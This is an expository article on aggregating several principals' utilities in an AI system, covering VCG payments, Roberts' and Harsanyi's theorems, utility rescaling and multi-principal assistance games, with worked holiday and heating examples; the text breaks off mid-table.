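# Combining many people's utilities in one AI with VCG-style mechanisms

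## One AI, many principals and the VCG mechanism

An AI system that serves several people has to choose one course of action for all of them, though they will usually want different things. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, gives the examples of an assistant helping a family plan a holiday and a developer training a language model on the judgements of annotators who disagree. Such systems need a rule for combining people's preferences into a single objective. The rule also affects what people tell the system, because anyone who can steer the result by exaggerating has a reason to do so. The chapter warns that annotators may label strategically if they think certain patterns of answers will benefit them.

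The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is the standard answer in economics to this second difficulty. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each person the loss their presence causes everyone else. With that charge, nobody can do better than by reporting their true values. Three economists developed its parts between 1961 and 1973 while studying markets, public goods and company managers. The truth-telling result depends on payments and a few other assumptions, which are harder to meet when deciding how an AI should behave than when deciding who gets a painting.

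An AI acts on behalf of $n$ people, its principals, and must pick one outcome from a set. Each principal $i$ has a utility function $v_i$, which assigns a number $v_i(x)$ to each outcome $x$ and represents $i$'s preferences over the outcomes and over gambles among them. Preferences alone don't fix the zero point or the unit of these numbers, so adding them across people assumes a common scale. The welfare of an outcome is the sum, possibly weighted, of the principals' utilities for it. The AI cannot observe $v_i$, only a report $\hat v_i$, which is whatever $i$ chooses to tell or show it.

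Suppose that A, B and C share an assistant that will book one of three holidays, X, Y or Z, and that their true values are these:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 12 |

If everyone reports honestly and the AI picks the option with the highest total, it books Y. A prefers X, and she can get it by claiming that X is worth 13 to her. That raises the total for X to 14, so X wins, and she gets a holiday worth 10 to her instead of 6. B drops from 5 to 0 and C from 2 to 1. C can likewise inflate Z. Once both do this, the outcome depends on who exaggerates more, and the sum that the AI maximises no longer measures anyone's welfare. A cap on the numbers prevents this only by luck. With a maximum of 10, A can't raise X, which she already values at 10, but C can raise Z from 8 to 10, and Z then wins by 14 to 13.

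### Why rules without payments fail

A rule is truthful (also called strategyproof or dominant-strategy incentive-compatible) if an honest report is each person's best choice whatever the others report. Simply adding up the reported utilities is not truthful. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, shows how few alternatives there are. It covers rules that choose one of at least three outcomes without a lottery, where people may rank the outcomes in any order and each outcome wins under some set of reports. The only truthful rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite outcome.

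Part of the reason is that a truthful rule cannot respond to how much A prefers X to Y, which a sum of utilities depends on. If B's and C's reports are fixed, A can bring about certain outcomes by varying her own report. The rule must give her the one she likes best among them, since otherwise she would send the report that produces it, and her favourite depends only on how she ranks them. If A decided everything, she would have no reason to lie, but the AI would book X even if B and C each lost a thousand by it.

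The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not cover every case. A majority vote between two outcomes is truthful, and the chapter *Aggregation* describes truthful rules for restricted preferences, for instance when the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point. The theorem also does not apply when the rule can charge people. As the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* explain, it assumes that people can have arbitrary preferences over everything the rule decides, but everybody prefers paying less to paying more. Charges also let people show how strongly they want something, because a person who wants X badly will accept a higher price for it.

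Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The VCG Mechanism*, set the two kinds of rule side by side. A voting rule takes in rankings and returns an outcome. A mechanism with payments takes in numerical values and returns an outcome together with a payment $p_i$ for each person. They assume that utility is quasilinear, which means that a person's final utility is the value of the outcome minus the payment:

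$$u_i = v_i(x) - p_i.$$

A unit of payment then costs a person the same amount of utility however much they have already paid and however rich they are.

### The rule and the payments

VCG has two parts. The choice rule picks an outcome $x^*$ with the highest reported welfare:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_x \sum_{i} \hat v_i(x).$$

The payment rule, in the form due to Clarke, charges each person the difference between what the others could have had without them and what the others get with them:

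$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*).$$

In the example, B and C together value X at 1, Y at 7 and Z at 12, so without A the AI would book Z. A's presence changes the choice to Y, which lowers the others' total by 12 − 7 = 5, so she pays 5. Without B, the totals for X, Y and Z are 11, 8 and 8, so X would win, and B pays 11 − 8 = 3. Without C, the totals are 10, 11 and 4, so Y still wins and C pays nothing. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the idea for a yes-or-no public decision, where whoever changes the decision pays the net value everyone else placed on the opposite decision.

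Now suppose A tells the same lie again, reporting 13 for X, and X wins. The others would have got a total of 12 from Z but get only 1 from X, so A pays 11 for a holiday worth 10 to her and ends with −1. If she had told the truth, she would have ended with 6 − 5 = 1. C also does worse by lying. If C reports 10 for Z, Z wins and C pays 7, ending with 8 − 7 = 1 instead of the 2 C would get by telling the truth.

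The mechanism can also be seen as giving each person a private price list, which the other people's reports fix in advance. A faces a price of 11 for X, 5 for Y and 0 for Z. Her report can affect which outcome she buys but not these prices. The table gives value minus price for each principal.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 11 = −1 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B | 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
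| C | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 8 − 7 = 1 |

At these prices all three would pick Y for themselves. *Mechanisms with Payments* states that, in general, a mechanism is truthful exactly when each person's payment depends only on the others' reports and the chosen outcome, and that outcome is the best available purchase for every person at those prices. A first-price auction fails this test because the winner pays their own bid, so they gain by lowering it to just above the second-highest bid.

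### The proof

The rows of the last table resemble each other. A's row is the row of totals (11, 13, 12) with 12 taken off each entry, and the rows for B and C are the totals less 11. The whole proof of truthfulness is in that observation. Substitute the payment into the utility of person $i$:

$$u_i = \Big[\, v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*) \Big] - h_i, \qquad h_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x).$$

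The term $h_i$ contains nothing that $i$ reports, so $i$ can only affect the bracket, and only by changing $x^*$. Person $i$ therefore wants the AI to pick the outcome that maximises $v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x)$. The AI actually maximises $\hat v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x)$. If $i$ reports honestly, the two expressions are the same, so the AI picks the best outcome for $i$ and no other report can do better. The argument doesn't assume that the others are honest, so A does best by telling the truth even if B and C are lying.

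"Best" allows for ties, so the theorem rules out gains from lying but not lies that leave the liar just as well off. For example, A could report 11 for X instead of 10 and nothing would change, since X would still lose by 12 to 13.

The proof also works for any other $h_i$ that does not depend on $i$'s own report. The resulting mechanisms are called Groves mechanisms, and the simplest sets $h_i$ to zero. Each person then receives the others' total value for the chosen outcome. In the example, A gets 7, B gets 8 and C gets 11, so each ends with the full welfare of 13, and someone must fund the 26 units of payments. *Auction Design* (Roth, 2025) gives a smaller example in which two bidders value an item at 5 and 8, and the zero version pays the loser 8.

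Clarke's choice of $h_i$ avoids this. The others can never do better at $x^*$ than at the outcome that is best for them, so no payment is negative and the mechanism runs no deficit. People also do at least as well by taking part as by staying out, as Procaccia and colleagues prove. If A had stayed out, the AI would have booked Z, which is worth 0 to her, but by taking part she nets 1. Without B, the AI would have booked X, which is worth 0 to B, but by taking part B nets 2, and C breaks even.

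These guarantees depend on the setting. Procaccia and colleagues also work through a routing problem in which each link in a network belongs to a player who bears a cost if traffic uses it. Removing a player here also removes the routes that use their link. The cheapest route costs 70, and if either of its two links is removed, the cheapest remaining route costs 90. The mechanism pays the two owners 50 and 60, a total of 110, which is 40 more than the route costs. When the principals supply something, whoever runs the mechanism may have to put money in.

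A designer who dislikes these sums has little room to change them. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, states Green and Laffont's theorem that if people may have any values, a truthful mechanism that always picks the welfare-maximising outcome must use Groves payments. The designer can choose only the terms $h_i$ in those payments.

### Vickrey, Clarke and Groves

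This line of work began with a problem in which a central agent depends on reports from interested parties. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey imagined a public agency through which all trade in some commodity must pass. To find the efficient quantities, the agency needs the traders' true supply and demand curves, but traders gain by understating them. Vickrey proposed paying a supplier, for each unit, the price that would have prevailed if that supplier had stopped at that unit, so that misreporting brings no gain. But the agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey doubted that anybody could justify carrying out the scheme in full. He had more hope for selling a single item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. This rule is VCG for one indivisible good. If two bidders value the good at 7 and 3, the first wins and pays 3, which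 is the value the second loses by not getting it.

A decade later, Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, considered shared goods, such as a public service provided at one level for everyone. This more closely matches an AI that must behave in one way towards all its principals. People who pay in proportion to the demand they reveal will understate it. Clarke split each contribution into a fixed part, which a person's own report cannot change, and a variable part, which follows the cost their demand imposes minus the others' demand. Each person then chooses separately at their own prices, and all choose the same quantity, just as A, B and C all pick Y in the price table. Total contributions at least cover the cost of supply and usually leave a surplus.

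Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, applied the problem to a firm. The head of a conglomerate coordinates divisions whose circumstances only their managers know, and a manager may benefit from sending the head false information. Groves looked for compensation rules that would make managers truthful even if the head knew only their messages and not how accurate those messages were. An AI that sees only its principals' reports is in a similar position. The important difference is that the managers exist to serve the firm's total payoff, whereas the AI exists to serve the principals, and it is debatable whether their total utility is the right thing to serve.

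### Affine maximisers and Roberts' theorem

Welfare need not count everybody equally for the mechanism to stay truthful. An affine maximiser is a rule that picks the outcome with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i \hat v_i(x) + c(x),$$

where $w_i$ is a weight on person $i$ and $c(x)$ is a fixed bonus for outcome $x$ that no report can change. The rule may also exclude some outcomes from the start. To keep people honest, the AI computes the loss that person $i$ causes to the rest of this expression and divides it by $w_i$, which converts it back into $i$'s own units. The proof is the one above with weights carried through.

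If C has a weight of 2 and the others stay at 1, the totals become 12 for X, 15 for Y and 20 for Z, so the AI books Z. A and B pay nothing, because Z would still win if either were absent. Without C, the other two would have had 11 from Y, but they get 4 from Z. C pays their loss of 7 divided by C's weight, which is 3.5. Doubling the weight halves the price C pays for Z, and C ends with 4.5, compared with 2 under the unweighted rule. A bonus can also change the result. With equal weights, a bonus of 2 for Z raises its total to 14, above Y's. A designer might use such a bonus to favour the status quo or a cautious option.

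Roberts proved in 1979 that every deterministic rule that payments can make truthful is an affine maximiser, provided that there are at least three outcomes, people may assign any real values to them, and every outcome wins under some set of reports. In the exact form given in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010), the weights are non-negative and not all zero, so a dictatorship, which puts weight on only one person, counts as an extreme case. Dobzinski and Nisan call the original proof "somewhat 'magical'" and give another in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan give two more in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*.

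The theorem rules out some attractive objectives. One is to pick the outcome at which the worst-off principal does best. With honest reports in the example, the lowest value is 0 at X, 2 at Y and 0 at Z, so the AI books Y. If A's values were instead 10 for X, 12 for Y and 3 for Z, the lowest value at Z would be 3, against 2 at Y, and the AI would switch to Z, even though A's preference for Y over Z had grown from 6 to 9. No prices can make this rule truthful. The prices A faces depend only on B and C, so they are the same in both cases. But for A to report honestly, Y can cost A at most 6 more than Z in the first case and must cost at least 9 more in the second. The rule violates a condition that every truthful mechanism satisfies, which *Mechanisms with Payments* calls weak monotonicity: when a change in one person's report moves the choice from one outcome to another, that person's value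 for the new outcome must not have fallen relative to the old.

A designer who insists on truthful reports from people with unrestricted values can therefore do little more than set the weights, set the bonuses and exclude outcomes. Roberts' theorem doesn't determine which weights to use, since that depends on how one compares different people's utilities. Marchant and Mishra, in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*, note that the theorem fails for two outcomes, where majority voting is an easy counterexample. It can also fail when people's values follow a known pattern. In an auction, for example, each bidder may care only about the goods they receive, and Dobzinski and Nisan offered their proof partly in the hope of extending the theorem to such cases. A shared assistant may well face similarly restricted values, but the full theorem is the safer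 guide for an AI whose principals might care about anything.

### What the proof takes for granted

The most important assumption is quasilinear utility. Under it, A's 10 means that she would pay up to 10 units to have X rather than Z. *Mechanisms with Payments* observes that this assumption makes utilities comparable across people, so the example's common scale comes from the payments, and the AI is adding up willingness to pay. Clarke made the corresponding assumption for public goods, that a person's demand for the good does not change with their income. This is a reasonable approximation for small sums but a poor one for large sums or for people with very different wealth. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) relaxes quasilinearity somewhat. It shows that a version of Roberts' theorem, with willingness to pay in place of value, still holds on what it calls parallel domains,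 provided that nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy.

The proof also assumes that people's values are private and that they know their own values. Privacy requires that A's value for X not depend on something only B has found out. Groves likewise assumed that what one manager observes carries no information about the other divisions. Clarke acknowledged that in any realistic setting most people would have little reason to spend effort working out their own values. He suggested that many would let the government estimate their demand from things like income, while people with unusual tastes might form groups to report for them. An AI's principals are often in a worse position than Clarke's citizens because they may have to judge unfamiliar kinds of outcomes. VCG gives them no reason to lie about what they believe they want, but it doesn't help them form correct beliefs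 about it.

The AI must also find the exact maximum. The proof relies on the chosen outcome being at least as good as every alternative, so if the AI finds only a nearly best outcome, someone may be able to gain by lying. The proof also covers only one person's lie at a time, so a group may still be able to gain by coordinating their reports.

Finally, people have to understand, or at least trust, that reporting honestly is in their interest. Procaccia and colleagues report that Facebook, Twitter (now X) and Google have all at some point sold advertising positions through VCG auctions, and that advertisers found it hard to predict what they would pay, especially when the platform used complex methods to forecast clicks. Similarly, a principal who cannot follow how the AI arrived at a charge of 5 has to trust the designer that a different report would not have lowered it.

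## Adding up utilities and choosing the weights

Under Roberts' theorem, the designer of a truthful AI must use a weighted sum of utilities and has little to decide except the weights. John Harsanyi had already derived a weighted sum in 1955, from premises that have nothing to do with lying. Even if the AI knew exactly what A, B and C want, so that nobody needed a reason to be honest, it would still have to decide how much a gain to one of them counts against a loss to another. VCG payments don't help with this, because the AI calculates them from a sum whose weights somebody has already chosen.

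### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person, and also whoever chooses on their behalf, obeys the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which means that they rank gambles by expected utility. He also assumed that the chooser respects unanimity. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, restate this for an AI: if all the humans prefer one gamble to another, the AI should prefer it too. The AI's own utility function $U$ must then have the form

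$$U(x) = w_1 v_1(x) + w_2 v_2(x) + \dots + w_n v_n(x),$$

where the weights are the same for every outcome. The theorem also requires people to agree on how likely things are. If they disagree, the weights may have to shift as events bear out one person's beliefs or another's.

The proof takes only a few steps. Write $v(x)$ for the list of everyone's utilities at $x$. Harsanyi's own version of unanimity was that the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. Two gambles with the same list must therefore get the same value from the AI, so $U(x) = f(v(x))$ for some function $f$. Now take a gamble that gives $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ otherwise. Each person values it at the average of their two utilities, and so does the AI, which means that

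$$f\big(p\,v(x) + (1-p)\,v(y)\big) = p\,f(v(x)) + (1-p)\,f(v(y)).$$

A function that satisfies this for every mixture is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant, which never affects a choice. Since the AI must also prefer one option to another whenever everyone strictly does, the weights can all be zero or more.

The essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* shows that the more familiar version of unanimity, about strict preference, is enough. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Suppose everyone is indifferent between two options but agrees which of two prizes is better. Now suppose we mix a tiny chance of the better prize into the first option and an equal chance of the worse prize into the second. Everyone now prefers the first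 option, so the AI must too. This holds however small the chance is, so the AI can't have preferred the second option before the prizes were added. Swapping the prizes shows that it didn't prefer the first either.

The essay says that people who dislike adding up utilities should learn to like it, because any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everybody. For example, suppose the AI follows a rule that favours equality and ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. Two principals can have either a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0, or a sure outcome that gives each of them 4. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each in expectation, but the AI chooses the sure outcome because the worst-off person gets 4 instead of 0. According to the essay, equality is valuable only because people are averse to risk, and their utility functions already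 account for that.

A commenter on the essay raised a harder case. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants 90% turned into staples. Without an AI they would fight, each with a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither of them worse off has to toss a coin. But no expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes, so the first premise about the AI rules out the fair solution. Someone in the thread suggested tossing the coin earlier, to decide which of two utility functions the AI gets. The commenter replied that this reaches the fair result without giving the AI preferences that favour it. A defender of the sum could say that if people care about having had a fair chance, their utility for an outcome should depend on how it came about. That preserves the theorem, but the AI then has to know much more about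 each outcome than who got what.

Other commenters worried about a "utility monster", someone who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so ends up with all of them. The essay's author answered that one can multiply the monster's utility function by a small number. The theorem allows this but doesn't determine what the number should be.

### No common unit

A's values of 10 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z mean that she is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. Values of 20, 12 and 0 mean the same thing, and so do 1, 0.6 and 0. B's values describe B's gambles in the same way. Neither set of gambles shows how a gain for A compares with a gain for B. Kopec and Wang's *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, slides for a Harvard class, contrasts this with temperature: 68 degrees Fahrenheit converts to 20 degrees Celsius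 because both scales measure the same thing, but there is no such conversion between two people's utility functions.

Here are the totals for the three holidays when the AI writes the same preferences down in four different ways.

| Scale | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as given | 11 | 13 | 12 | Y |
| A's numbers doubled | 21 | 19 | 12 | X |
| Everyone from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.80 | Z |
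| Everyone with equal variance | 2.76 | 4.42 | 4.44 | Z |

For the third row, the AI subtracts each person's lowest value and divides by the gap between their highest and lowest. A's values become 1, 0.6 and 0, and B's become 0, 1 and 0.8. C's lowest value is 1 and the gap is 7, so C's values become 0, 0.14 and 1. For the fourth row, the AI divides each person's values by their standard deviation over the three holidays, which is 4.11 for A, 2.16 for B and 3.09 for C. Y's total is then 1.46 + 2.31 + 0.65, and Z's is 0 + 1.85 + 2.59.

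All four rows represent everyone's preferences accurately and satisfy Harsanyi's premises, since changing a person's scale is the same as changing their weight. Each of the three holidays wins under some weights, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of them. It does rule out an AI that trades A off against B at one rate today and another tomorrow.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which of the people they will be, with an equal chance of being each. If they are neutral towards risk, they will maximise the average utility. But the first two rows of the table both give everyone equal weight, and the chosen holiday differs between them. The argument can't be used to pick an option until the chooser knows whether being A at X is better than being B at Y, and by how much.

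Some economists and philosophers think that people can compare one person's utility with another's. In an exercise for Kopec and Wang's class, each student divided one point of utility among four snacks, keeping the numbers roughly consistent with simple gambles. Each group then tried to agree on a single ranking of person-and-snack pairs, deciding, for example, whether Cade getting the bar is a better state to be in than Bo getting the chocolate. The sample answer puts Cade, who is vegan, first. Kopec and Wang consider comparisons between people to be fine if every member of a group knows what each outcome would be like for each of the others, and they all agree, including about gambles. That condition is hard for a family to meet, and much harder for a million strangers who share an AI. Their slides also quote computer scientists who wrote in 2021 that comparable utilities are "rarely disputed",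 and an economist who wrote a year later that comparisons are "scientifically impossible". A designer who reads only one of these literatures may not notice that whether to treat utilities as comparable is a choice.

### Three ways to rescale, and what each costs

VCG avoids the problem by measuring everything in money, so the first row of the table is the right one. But if A became much richer and was willing to pay twice as much for everything, the AI would move from the first row to the second and book X, even though her preferences among the holidays hadn't changed. Money makes the sum well defined, but it gives more weight to people who can spend freely. Sometimes an application has a natural unit of its own. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, give the example of computer scientists who study traffic and add up minutes of driving. A minute can matter more to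 one driver than to another, so adding up minutes is also a decision about weights.

The obvious alternative is to scale everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. Gonczarowski and Segev describe a 1999 result by Dhillon and Mertens that derives this rule from axioms. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that, under this rule, an option nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose the AI adds "stay at home" to the list and all three principals value it at 0. C's lowest value is now 0 instead of 1, so C's scaled values become 0.13 for X, 0.25 for Y and 1 for Z, while the scales of A and B don't change. Y's total rises to 1.85 and Z's stays at 1.80, so the AI books Y instead of Z. Dhillon and Mertens avoid this by assuming the list already includes the best and worst things that could happen to each person. For an AI with wide powers, those extremes may be very far apart, and someone with an especially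 terrible worst case would get very little weight in ordinary decisions.

Equal variance depends less on the extremes and more on how the AI counts the options. If it lists Z twice, say because there are two equally good flights, the standard deviations become 4.24, 1.92 and 3.27, which makes Y beat Z by 4.63 to 4.53.

Both methods also bring back the incentive to lie. If A reports honestly, Z wins under both methods and she gets nothing. She can make Y win under both by claiming that it is worth 7 to her instead of 6.

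Payments can't repair this, because the 0-to-1 rule fails weak monotonicity, just as the rule that favours the worst-off principal did. When A's true values are 10, 6 and 0, the AI books Z. If they were 5, 4 and 0, her scaled value for Y would be 0.8 and the AI would book Y, even though her preference for Y over Z had shrunk from 6 to 4. This happens because the rule computes A's weight from her own report, so a designer who wants VCG payments has to set the weights before the reports come in.

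Gonczarowski and Segev look for a scale that needs no outside comparison and ignores bad options. They keep the range from 0 to 1 but measure it only over the Pareto frontier, the options and gambles that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. If $v_i^{\max}$ and $v_i^{\min}$ are person $i$'s highest and lowest utilities on the frontier, welfare per head is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{v_i(x) - v_i^{\min}}{v_i^{\max} - v_i^{\min}},$$

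and the inefficiency of $x$ is the amount by which $V(x)$ falls short of the best available $V$. In the example X, Y and Z are all on the frontier, so the scaled values are those in the third row of the table. Z has an inefficiency of 0, Y of 0.02 and X of 0.27. Staying at home is off the frontier, because all three people prefer Y to it, and adding it to the list leaves these numbers alone.

They prove that this is the only measure that satisfies seven axioms, up to the choice of one overall unit. The familiar axioms are unanimity, equal treatment of people, and a rule that the inefficiency of a gamble is the average inefficiency of its outcomes. Others make the numbers comparable between situations. For instance, if two groups do not affect each other, the preferences of one must not alter comparisons that concern only the other. If any one of the seven axioms is dropped, other measures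 also satisfy the remaining six.

The measure can therefore quantify how much a rule loses when nobody can pay. Gonczarowski and Segev apply it to random serial dictatorship, in which people pick one object each in a random order, so nobody has a reason to lie. No truthful rule that uses only people's rankings can improve on this method's worst-case inefficiency by more than 28%.

As a goal for an AI, the measure has the same drawback as the ordinary 0-to-1 scale. Suppose a fourth traveller, D, values X at 5.01 and the other two holidays at 5. The scaling stretches that hundredth of a unit to a full point. X now has 2.00 against 1.74 for Y and 1.80 for Z, so D has sent the whole party to the place that B and C like least. The claim that D hardly cares is a comparison between people, and the only evidence for it is how D ranks the holidays against things that aren't on the list, for example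 whether D would give up X for a cup of coffee. Gonczarowski and Segev quote Arrow making a similar point in 1963. They say they built the measure for evaluation and policy discussion, where the people concerned aren't voting with it.

### One person against billions, and billions against one

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) considers a powerful AI that knows every human's utility function perfectly, scales the functions to equal variance, and maximises their sum. One of these billions of people, Bob, gives the top value to exactly one outcome and the bottom value to every other. Cederborg argues that Bob gets his outcome even if everyone else considers it the worst possible.

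The arithmetic supports this claim. With $N$ options, Bob's utility is 1 at one of them and 0 at the rest, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{N-1}/N$. Dividing by that raises his favourite above the other options by $N/\sqrt{N-1}$, or roughly $\sqrt{N}$. For an ordinary person who finds about half the options close to best and half close to worst, the gap between best and worst after scaling is about 2. With 101 options, Bob has 10.1 units against 2 for each opponent, so he outvotes five of them. To outvote eight billion, he needs about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ options. The options here include every AI that the first one could build as its successor. Cederborg mentions one family of designs in which each human has a delegate with anything from 0 to $10^{20}$ votes, and that family alone contains far more options than Bob needs.

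He finds the same flaw in two related scalings, called MD and MADAM. He takes all three from a paper that mostly discusses a different use for them, in which one person weighs up several moral theories. There the options are few, and it would be very odd for a theory to place value on another theory doing badly. The 0-to-1 scale is not on his list, and it does stop Bob, because his single peak can then never count for more than 1. So the argument defeats scaling by spread but not other ways of adding up utilities. It is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to use variance, because someone without Bob's strange preferences could send the AI the same report.

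Cederborg's wider complaint is about the reverse case, where many people hold hostile wishes about a few. He begins with voting rules that choose whichever option beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Under such a rule, if 51% of people mildly want the AI to hurt the other 49%, it will. Adding up utilities protects the 49% better because it takes account of how strong each preference is. On a 0-to-1 scale, 51 people who gain 0.01 each gain 0.51 in total, while 49 who lose 0.9 each lose 44.1. But this protection fails for one person among very many. If each of the others gains 0.001 from seeing her suffer, 1,001 of them outweigh the most she could lose.

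Cederborg uses an example to show that the difficulty isn't specific to any one formula. Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but everyone else wants the AI to alter him so that he stops liking it. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, while an AI that gives each person a real say over the preferences it adopts about them will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both what the group wants and give each person that say, and that a safe AI must give each person that say.

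Nobody who replied to Cederborg disputes the case of Bob and the variances. Seth Herd objects that developers won't aim at such targets, because an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and they would rather have one that serves their own goals. Cederborg answers that somebody could use an instruction-following AI to build an AI with such a target later.

Another commenter defended a rule that allows only changes that make nobody worse off. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and the fanatic resents every cake that a heretic gets. If the AI can make twenty more, it can give each heretic one and the fanatic eleven, and all ten are better off. Cederborg replied that among billions of people there will be somebody who would rather have no AI than one that lets heretics go unpunished, whatever they were offered. He also showed that the rule can block changes without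 any malice, using the example of two devotees of ancient Egyptian religion who each need the same stones to rebuild a different temple. The commenter eventually accepted that the original rule permits nothing, and moved on to filtering out preferences that simply oppose what somebody else wants.

This filter would remove a wish for Dave to suffer but keep everyone's wish that he stop cracking his knuckles. It also gives up one of Harsanyi's premises, because an AI that ignores some of what people want will sometimes reject an option that all of them prefer. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving each person the final word on their own affairs can have the same result. Cederborg, who refers to Sen's proof in the discussion, would presumably accept this result, since he cares about the safety of individuals and sees no independent group whose will the AI could fail to carry out.

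### Are preferences the right thing to add up?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI should aggregate preferences at all. They argue that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, and that sometimes even one person's values have no common measure. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, including oppressive ones, and people's answers depend on the question. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may measure how much immediate enjoyment the model would give, but it doesn't measure what the same users would consider acceptable once they had thought about the law and the interests of writers.

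They would have an AI follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those standards. They expect many AI systems with different standards, rather than a single one that maximises humanity's preferences. Their objections to the sum include that nobody could compute it for a whole society and that it gives people reasons to misreport.

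A defender of the sum can reply that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify what the utilities must represent. They could represent informed preferences, or a person's considered view of what is right, in which case the copyright example adds up the wrong utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own good, and say that the theorem applies most naturally to these. Using only welfare preferences would also exclude the hostile wishes in Cederborg's examples. The defender can add that standards don't remove trade-offs. If A thinks a good assistant would send everyone to X and C thinks it would send them to Z, the AI still has to book somewhere, and if its choices are consistent under risk and respect unanimity, some set of weights describes them.

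That last reply assumes that a rational agent, human or artificial, must rank everything on one scale, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny. If a person can't compare two values, there is no $v_i$ to put into the sum, and rescaling can't create one. The theorem doesn't apply to such a person, and a designer who assigns them numbers anyway is making the comparison for them. This is a strong reason not to use a sum to govern an assistant that advises people about their whole lives. It matters much less for a holiday, where most people can say roughly how much of one thing they would give up for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks of that kind.

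VCG was designed to address the complaint about misreporting, at least where people can pay. The complaint also applies to agreed standards, because if A knows that the assistant will follow whatever standard the three of them settle on, she has a reason to argue for one that happens to favour X.

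## A robot that learns from several people at once

A loses almost nothing by arguing for a convenient standard or typing a false number into a form. But an AI can also learn what people want by watching what they do, and then A has to act out her lie. If she wants a robot to think that she likes cold rooms, she has to sit in one. In 2020 a group at Berkeley asked whether the burden of acting out a lie could keep people honest without payments.

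### From one person to several

The group started from a model with only one person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human knows what she wants and a robot doesn't, but both receive the human's reward, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn. In the paper's example, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she made two staples, she would earn 1.02, but the robot would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1.00, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

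When a robot learns from only one person, she has no reason to deceive it, since they share the same goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that in a similar game, the human's best message is always the honest one.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors suggested extending the model to a group of people with competing aims, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) did so. The robot in that paper maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, while each person cares only about their own. A person's interests therefore differ from the robot's, and someone who knows how the robot learns can mislead it.

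The simplest version is the "bandit apprentice" game, named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing among slot machines. Each person knows what every option is worth to them. People take turns controlling the robot, and whoever is in control picks an option and earns its value. The robot sees the choice but not the value earned. After everyone has had $T$ turns, the robot picks one option, aiming for the highest total value across everyone. To put people on a common scale, the game assumes that each person's values add up to 1, so someone who cares about a single option gives it a value of 1, while someone equally happy with ten options gives each 0.1.

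### A lie about the heating

Suppose A and B have separate offices and will soon share one. A robot records the temperature each of them sets now, and will later control the heating in the shared office. A likes 20 degrees and B likes 24. Each person's discomfort over a week is the square of the difference between the temperature and their ideal, so a week at 22 gives each of them a discomfort of 4. The robot has this formula, treats each person's setting as their ideal, and picks the average of the two settings, which minimises total discomfort. The office dials go from 16 to 24 in whole degrees, so A can exaggerate by choosing a setting below 20, but B can't choose one above 24.

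| A's setting | Robot's setting | A's weekly cost, shared office | A's weekly cost, own office | VCG charge |
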